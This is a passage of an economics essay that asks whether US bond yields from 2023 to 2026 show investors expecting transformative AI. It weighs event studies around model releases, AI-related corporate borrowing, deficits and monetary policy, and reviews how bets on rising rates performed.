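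Yields move every day for many reasons, so Andrews and Farboodi checked whether chance could explain the result. In a permutation test, they replaced the real release dates with randomly chosen trading days, keeping the same number in each year, and repeated the analysis 5,000 times. They assumed that release dates within a year are effectively random, which might be wrong if laboratories respond to each other's releases. They therefore ran a second test that kept the real dates but shifted the yield data forwards or backwards by up to 199 trading days. That test covers only releases up to early July 2025.

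They also used Metaculus forecasts to judge whether each release was good or bad news about the speed of AI progress. The median forecast for the arrival of general AI moved earlier around the time of 17 releases and later around the time of the other 13. The table gives the probability of results at least as extreme as those observed if releases had no effect, corrected for the number of bonds tested. The window is the number of trading days before and after each release.

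| Releases | Random dates, 15-day window | Random dates, 30-day window | Shifted yields, 15-day window | Shifted yields, 30-day window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 0.039 | 0.132 | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| 17 with forecasts moving earlier | 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| 13 with forecasts moving later | 0.976 | 0.744 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Across all 30 releases, only the first result passes the usual 5% threshold, so the evidence that yields stayed lower for six weeks is weak. The evidence is much stronger for the 17 releases that brought forecasts forward. In the shorter window, yields also tended to fall more when the Metaculus forecast shifted earlier by a larger amount. The rank correlation, which would be 1 if ranking the releases by forecast shift and by fall in yields gave the same order, was 0.50 for ten-year Treasuries and 0.61 for ten-year TIPS.

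The fall in yields around those 17 releases held up fairly well in further checks. Dropping any one release made little difference. This matters because GPT-4 came out four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. When certain pairs or trios of releases were dropped, yields still fell, but the result was no longer statistically significant. The pattern at long maturities remained after controls for economic surprises, stock market volatility and the tone of the news. It also remained when Andrews and Farboodi drew their random dates from days with other scheduled news, such as Federal Reserve meetings, inflation reports or Treasury auctions.

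Share prices give more reason for doubt. Neither the S&P 500 nor Nvidia's shares showed a clear pattern around the releases, even though Nvidia sells chips to several of the laboratories. It would be odd for news about AI to affect government bonds but not Nvidia's shares. But those shares are very volatile, so a modest effect would be hard to detect.

### Why did yields fall?

In the baseline model, faster AI progress should raise yields. If the model is right, yields fell after a typical release because investors lowered either their forecast of annual consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points (assuming σ = 2) or their estimate of the annual chance of extinction or limitless abundance by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, the first figure adds up to 1.47 points, most of the 1.8% growth that Chow and colleagues assume without transformative AI. It is hard to believe that three years of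 AI progress made investors that pessimistic about growth.

A lower risk of extinction can't be the whole explanation either. Extinction would make ordinary bonds and inflation-linked bonds (TIPS) equally worthless, so a change in its probability should move both prices in the same proportion. But long-term ordinary bonds rose in price relative to TIPS, which suggests that investors also expected less inflation. Andrews and Farboodi therefore turn to models in which good news about AI lowers yields.

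Those models don't explain why yields didn't rise around the releases where forecasts moved later. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that even these releases were good news in other ways. On a separate Metaculus question, the probability of human-level AI before 2040 rose by an average of 0.5 percentage points around them, compared with 1.3 around the other 17. But almost all of this difference comes from releases in 2022 and 2023, because by late 2023 the forecast was already above 95%.

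Andrews and Farboodi have changed their interpretation since the first version of their paper, *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025). In that version, they studied only releases from 2023 and 2024, included the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek and did not use Metaculus forecasts. They found that yields fell by more than 12 basis points and concluded that new models might have made investors more pessimistic about growth. They had expected unusually large moves in both directions, but the moves were of ordinary size and tended to be downward. The newer version adds a year of data, and yields also fell around the forecast-advancing releases when the 2025 releases are considered separately. But they added the Metaculus split, which now provides the strongest evidence, after seeing the first results.

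The economist Daniel Björkegren built on the first version by separating closed-weight models, which companies keep on their own servers, from open-weight models, which anyone can download. Andrews and Farboodi report that he found yields fell around closed releases but rose around open ones. This might be because closed models concentrate profits among a few companies and their shareholders, while open models spread the gains more widely. That would fit Maresca's explanation for falling yields, that bondholders miss out on the gains from AI. When Andrews and Farboodi added 14 releases by Meta and DeepSeek, whose main models were open-weight, the fall in yields became less statistically significant.

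### What technology companies expect

Investment is another clue to what people with money at stake believe. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle together invested $155 billion in 2022 and $381 billion in 2025. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) estimates that their annual investment will reach about $1.1 trillion in 2027, and examines how productive AI must have become for the spending to break even.

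They assume that a quarter of AI equipment wears out each year, so the $155 billion spent in 2022 would have maintained equipment worth $620 billion. From 2024 to 2027, the companies are expected to invest $2,452 billion. If m is the factor by which AI has become more productive, and the companies expand their equipment by the same factor, the calculation is

620 × (1.75m − 0.75) = 2,452

which gives m ≈ 2.7. The spending has to pay for the extra equipment and also replace what wears out. This is what managers seem to believe, and Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that they might be wrong, or that each company might be investing as if it will beat the others.

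Wachter and Wachter then assume a 50% chance of another productivity jump of the same size in 2029, and again in 2030. AI adds 5%, 20% or 58% to GDP by 2030, depending on how many of these jumps happen. They infer longer-run growth of about 7% a year from share prices, with great uncertainty. The investment data therefore support the first jump, but the estimates of later growth depend on the assumed probabilities and on the stock market being right.

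Despite this growth, the safe interest rate in the model rises by only about half a percentage point, because people don't know when the jumps will come and save as a precaution. The extra return they demand on shares rises by about three points. These figures assume moderately cautious investors. If investors were much less averse to risk, the safe rate would rise by about two points.

A half-point rise would be easy to miss because it is smaller than the baseline model's error without AI. Bond investors could therefore be expecting growth far above anything in recent American history without this being obvious from yields.

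Jonathan Wachter, who works at the hedge fund Point72, has written about AI and interest rates, though his paper does not represent the fund's views. If Andrews and Farboodi are right, enough investors also act on AI news to affect Treasury yields. In that case, a low rate doesn't necessarily mean that the market has dismissed AI, because yields fell when AI seemed to be advancing faster.

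## What interest rates did from 2023 to 2026

Real interest rates looked too low for markets to be expecting transformative AI soon when "AGI and the EMH" came out, and they have nearly doubled since. The table shows the yield on 30-year TIPS. The monthly averages come from the St. Louis Fed's FRED series *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 30-Year Constant Maturity* (2026), and the August 2026 figure comes from the Federal Reserve's *H.15 Selected Interest Rates* (2026).

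| Date | 30-year US real yield |
|---|---|
| End of 2022 | 1.6% |
| January 2023, average | 1.42% |
| October 2023, average | 2.48% |
| September 2024, average | 1.93% |
| December 2025, average | 2.58% |
| May 2026, average | 2.73% |
| 4 August 2026 | 2.96% |

Yields have risen further since August. The ordinary 30-year Treasury bond yielded 5.18% on 4 August and 5.295% on 23 November (Dow Jones, *30-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 5.295%*, 2026). If investors still expected inflation of about 2.2%, its real yield in November was a little over 3%. The 10-year real yield rose more, from 2.40% on 4 August to 2.95% on 3 December (Lange, *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation*, 2026).

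Higher expected inflation doesn't explain the rise in 2026. Breakeven inflation, the gap between the yields on ordinary bonds and TIPS, is a rough measure of the inflation investors expect. At 30 years it was 2.22% in December 2025 (FRED, *30-year Breakeven Inflation Rate*, 2026) and 2.20% in July 2026 (later FRED update), while the real yield rose by about 0.4 points over roughly the same period. Chinn (2026) found in *Is It Real?* that real rates also accounted for most of the rise in 10-year yields after 27 February. Consumer prices rose by 4.1% in the year to October, but bond prices suggest that investors expected the high inflation to be temporary.

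### How much AI could the rise contain?

The shortcut from the 2023 argument can be turned around to convert a rise in yields into a probability:

probability of transformative AI within T years ≈ 1 − e^(−added yield × T)

The 30-year real yield rose by about 1.4 percentage points between the end of 2022 and August 2026. If AI caused the whole rise, the formula gives 1 − e^(−0.014 × 30), or 34%. The fuller year-by-year calculation gives about 38%.

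AI did not cause all of this rise. The News International's *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (2026) reports an estimate by strategists at the Dutch bank ING that AI explains about a fifth of the recent rise in long-dated yields. A fifth of 1.4 points is 0.28 points, which would correspond to an 8% or 9% chance of transformative AI. This is only an illustration, because it applies ING's fraction to the whole period since 2022 and assumes that σ is 1, that transformative AI means either 30% growth or extinction, and that investors gave it no weight in 2022.

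The answer also depends on whether we use the change in the yield or its level. The baseline model predicts a rate of 2.8% without AI. The actual rate was 1.2 points below that in 2022 and 0.16 points above it by August 2026. Taken literally, the 0.16-point excess implies a chance of about 5%, but a model that was 1.2 points too high in 2022 can't reliably distinguish 5% from 34%.

Very short timelines are easier to judge because they would raise yields a lot. In the year-by-year calculation, a 50% chance of transformative AI within ten years would add nearly five points to the 10-year real yield, which has risen by about 1.35 points since the end of 2022. Even if AI explained all of that rise, the calculation would give only about a 17% chance.

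Halperin took a similar view in the Mercatus Center interview, recorded on 31 March 2026. The 30-year real rate was then 2.75%, which he called the highest in 20 or 25 years but within historical norms. He said it was far from what he would expect if investors shared the beliefs of his friends in San Francisco. He attributed the rise since the pandemic mainly to monetary policy and the fight against inflation.

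The dot-com boom supports his point about historical norms. According to The News International, the 10-year real yield reached 4% then, a percentage point higher than now. American growth reached roughly 4% in those years. A real yield of 3% is therefore well within what an ordinary technology boom can produce.

### Borrowing to build data centres

AI can also raise interest rates without anyone expecting to be much richer. Suppose a company expects a new data centre to earn 8% a year after inflation. It will be willing to borrow at 3%, and if several large companies want to do this at once, lenders can charge more. The company's profits might come from customers who would otherwise have bought something else, so the economy need not grow any faster. Even if the 8% estimate is wrong, the borrowing would still push up rates in the meantime.

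The borrowing is large enough to affect interest rates. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle issued about $160 billion of dollar bonds in the first three quarters of 2026, according to Newsroom America's *AI Bond Boom Lifts US Treasury Yields, AMRO Analysis Finds* (2026). This was about a fifth of what the US Treasury raised from 10-, 20- and 30-year bonds over the same period. The companies' bonds had an average maturity of 16.5 years, so they competed with the Treasury's for investors willing to lend for a long time.

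Leilei Lu and Fan Xia, economists at AMRO, which monitors East and Southeast Asian economies, studied how Treasury yields moved when these companies announced new bonds. Their sample covers 14 deals between January 2023 and October 2026 and excludes announcements that coincided with major economic data releases.

On announcement days, the 10-year Treasury yield rose by 3.8 basis points more than on other days. The real yield rose by 3.1 basis points more, while expected inflation did not change significantly. The term premium, the extra return investors want for holding long-term bonds, rose by about 2.5 basis points. This suggests that investors wanted a higher return for holding the new debt, though Lu and Xia think part of the rise in real yields may reflect the amount of investment the AI boom requires.

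If all 14 moves had been permanent, they would add up to about half a percentage point. The total effect could be larger, because investors often anticipate large deals, or smaller, because a yield that jumps on one day may fall back over the next week. *The Limits of AI Debt as a Driver of Treasury Yields* (2026), by the financial data company MSCI, gives a reason to expect the effect to weaken over time. The companies have had to pay increasingly more than the Treasury to borrow, which makes their bonds a less close substitute for government debt. MSCI adds that the amount of borrowing could still affect the whole bond market.

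### Growth, deficits and the Fed

ING's strategists attribute about 70% of AI's effect to expectations of faster productivity growth and about 25% to corporate debt. If these proportions held for the whole 1.4-point rise, growth expectations would account for 0.2 points and the debt for 0.07. Jacob Manoukian, who heads US investment strategy at JPMorgan Private Bank, also thinks bond investors may be anticipating a productivity boom, an explanation he says gets "a little bit less airtime" (Yasmin, 2026, *Bond market may be pricing AI productivity gains as yields rise*). He didn't estimate the size of the effect.

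Both accounts are hard to reconcile with Andrews and Farboodi's finding that yields tended to fall when new AI models came out. The accounts could still be right if investors learn about productivity mainly from company earnings and economic data. But then the rise in yields would be evidence about the usefulness of existing AI, but only very weak evidence about when transformative AI will arrive.

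ING itself ranks inflation and government deficits ahead of AI as causes of the rise in yields. *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (Robertson 2026, for Reuters) reported that the American deficit was heading for about $1.9 trillion in 2026, or 6% of GDP. By mid-August, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and similar companies had issued almost $220 billion of bonds, already twice the total for 2025. The government borrows much more than these companies, but their borrowing has grown faster. Large American deficits are not new, so they can explain the recent rise only if investors have become less willing to finance them.

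The economist Robin Brooks (2026) thinks this is what happened. In *Is the AI Buildout Pushing Up Yields?*, he compares how much companies and the government each borrow beyond what they save. Companies' net borrowing is far below its level in the technology boom of the early 2000s, while the government's is unusually high.

Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, used a fall in AI shares to test whether the data-centre building boom was holding up long-term yields. The shares fell after the midterm elections in November, when investors were worried about stricter permits and regulation for data centres. If the boom had been holding up long-term yields, they should have fallen too. The rate that bond prices imply for a ten-year loan starting in ten years did not fall that week, although the ordinary two-year and ten-year yields did. Brooks concluded that deficits were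 responsible for the rise in long-term yields.

This is decent evidence against the borrowing explanation, because fewer data centres would mean fewer long-term bonds. It is weaker evidence about growth expectations, because someone who expects AI to transform the economy in the 2040s has little reason to change their mind over a delay in building permits. A jobs report that same week showed 165,000 new jobs instead of the 70,000 forecast, which would normally push yields up.

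By contrast, three weeks earlier, on 15 October, the 10-year yield fell by 9 basis points and the 30-year yield by 10, even though two inflation reports had come in higher than expected. Yardeni (2026), in *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields*, links the fall to doubts about whether AI investment would pay off. Bonds issued by CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, had dropped below 80 cents on the dollar. The research firm Gartner had estimated that data centre operators would need $8.5 trillion of revenue through 2030 to earn a healthy return, against a projected $3.6 trillion.

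Yardeni's explanation is that investors lowered their forecasts of economic growth. Frightened investors may also have moved money from risky AI debt into Treasuries, which would lower yields even if nobody changed their growth forecast. In either case, the scare was about spending over the next few years. It is good evidence that the AI boom affects yields, but not that investors expect growth of 30%.

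Monetary policy probably explains much of the rise since the summer. Between 4 August and 15 October, the two-year Treasury yield rose by 0.57 percentage points, the ten-year yield by 0.47 and the thirty-year yield by 0.25. Monetary policy should move shorter-term yields most, as happened here. A new belief about the 2040s should have moved the thirty-year yield at least as much as the others. By August, investors were already expecting the Fed to raise short-term rates. The conflict with Iran had pushed up oil prices and added to worries about inflation.

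None of this reliably shows how much each cause contributed to the 1.4-point rise. The deficit and monetary policy explanations have the advantage of not requiring investors to have changed their minds about the distant future. AI borrowing probably contributed, and hopes of faster growth perhaps did too, but there is no good evidence that either accounts for most of the rise.

### How the recommended bets turned out

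Chow and colleagues suggested two simple ways to bet on higher rates. One was to short LTPZ, a fund that holds long-term TIPS. The other was to buy TBF, a fund that gains when ordinary long-term Treasuries lose value. They calculated that a three-percentage-point rise in rates would reduce LTPZ's value by 60%. Rates actually rose about half that much, over almost four years.

The delay was expensive because a short seller has to pay the lender all the income the bonds produce, which for TIPS includes the inflation adjustment. The table shows the estimated result for an investor who shorted $100 of each kind of bond at the end of 2022 and bought them back in late November 2026.

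| | Long-term TIPS | Long-term ordinary Treasuries |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in yield | 1.5 points | 1.3 points |
| Gain from lower bond prices | $26 | $21 |
| Income and inflation adjustment owed | −$17 | −$15 |
| Profit before interest | $9 | $6 |
| Interest on the sale proceeds | $19 | $19 |
| Total profit | $28 | $25 |

These are estimates from yields, not the funds' published returns. They use the durations given in "AGI and the EMH" (20 years for LTPZ and 18 for TBF) and assume average yields of 2.3% on TIPS and 4.6% on ordinary bonds. Total inflation is about 13%, and the proceeds of the short sale earn about 4.5% a year in Treasury bills. The calculation leaves out the fee for borrowing the bonds.

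Most of the profit is therefore interest on the sale proceeds. A hedge fund would receive most of that interest, but a small investor's broker might keep it, leaving the investor a profit of less than $10 over four years. TBF passes interest on to its shareholders, but it charges fees and loses some return by resetting its position every day. After these costs, $100 in TBF probably grew to about $130. In Treasury bills, $100 would have grown to about $119 with almost no risk.

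An investor who shorted long-term TIPS in October 2023 would have lost money over the following year, because the real yield had fallen by 0.55 percentage points by September. At a duration of 20 years, the loss would have been about 11%, plus the income owed on the bonds. "AGI and the EMH" had warned that rates might fall before rising and force investors to close their positions early.

AI shares did far better. The Nasdaq 100, an index dominated by large technology companies, rose from about 10,940 at the end of 2022 to 26,887 in early December 2026, which would have turned $100 into about $246 before dividends. Nvidia's shares rose more than tenfold by the end of 2025.

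The comparison somewhat overstates the case for shares, since they could have fallen sharply, and a short position in bonds might have paid off in some of the same scenarios. But it supports the commenters who said in 2023 that believers in AI had better investments than shorting bonds. Shares may be a good investment for someone who expects AI to be profitable, even if their prices are a poor gauge of AI timelines for the reasons Chow and colleagues gave. AI only had to be useful for investors to make money on chipmakers, while the bond bet needed long-term rates to rise quickly and would have paid equally well if deficits had caused the rise.

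### Borrowing at a fixed rate

"AGI and the EMH" also recommends borrowing at low interest rates to spend the money early. This avoids the short seller's timing problem, because a fixed-rate borrower can't be forced to close the position if yields fall for a year.

The results depend heavily on the rate. The Treasury could borrow for 30 years at about 4% at the end of 2022. Inflation has averaged a little over 3% a year since then, so anyone who had borrowed at that rate would have paid less than 1% a year after inflation so far. But households and charities can't borrow at the Treasury's rate. A new 30-year American mortgage cost about 6.3% in January 2023, or roughly 3% after inflation. That was still reasonable for someone who expected money to be worthless within a decade, but it was nearly twice the 1.6% that had made borrowing look cheap.

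A borrower who gave the money away has no investment return to calculate. The loan was worthwhile if a grant in 2023 did more good than the same grant would have done later, after allowing for the interest, and higher bond yields are not evidence either way.

### Forecasters and investors in 2026

Cotra's 2022 timeline now implies a higher interest rate than it did when Chow and colleagues used it, because a 30-year bond bought today covers fewer of the years with a 2% annual chance of transformative AI and more of those with a 4% chance. If transformative AI has not arrived by the end of 2026, and the 4% chance continues beyond 2052, her timeline gives about a two-in-three chance that it arrives in the following thirty years. By the shortcut, this would add 3.6 points to the 30-year real yield, compared with 3.4 in the original calculation. The yield has risen by less than half that since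 2022, and AI may not have caused all of the rise.

Other forecasters expect powerful AI much sooner. By late 2023, forecasters on Metaculus were already almost certain that human-level AI would arrive before 2040. In the Mercatus Center interview, Halperin said people in San Francisco were moving tens of billions of dollars because they believed another industrial revolution was close. He thought something like the dot-com boom was quite plausible in the near term, and that a much more dramatic acceleration might come in perhaps twenty years.

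However, human-level AI and 30% growth are different predictions. A machine could pass every test in the Metaculus question years before businesses reorganised around it, or before it could build factories and run laboratories without human help. So an investor could agree with the Metaculus forecast and still be willing to hold a 30-year bond at a real yield of 3%. Someone who expects 30% growth within ten years would disagree with today's bond prices almost as much as they would have disagreed with prices in 2023.
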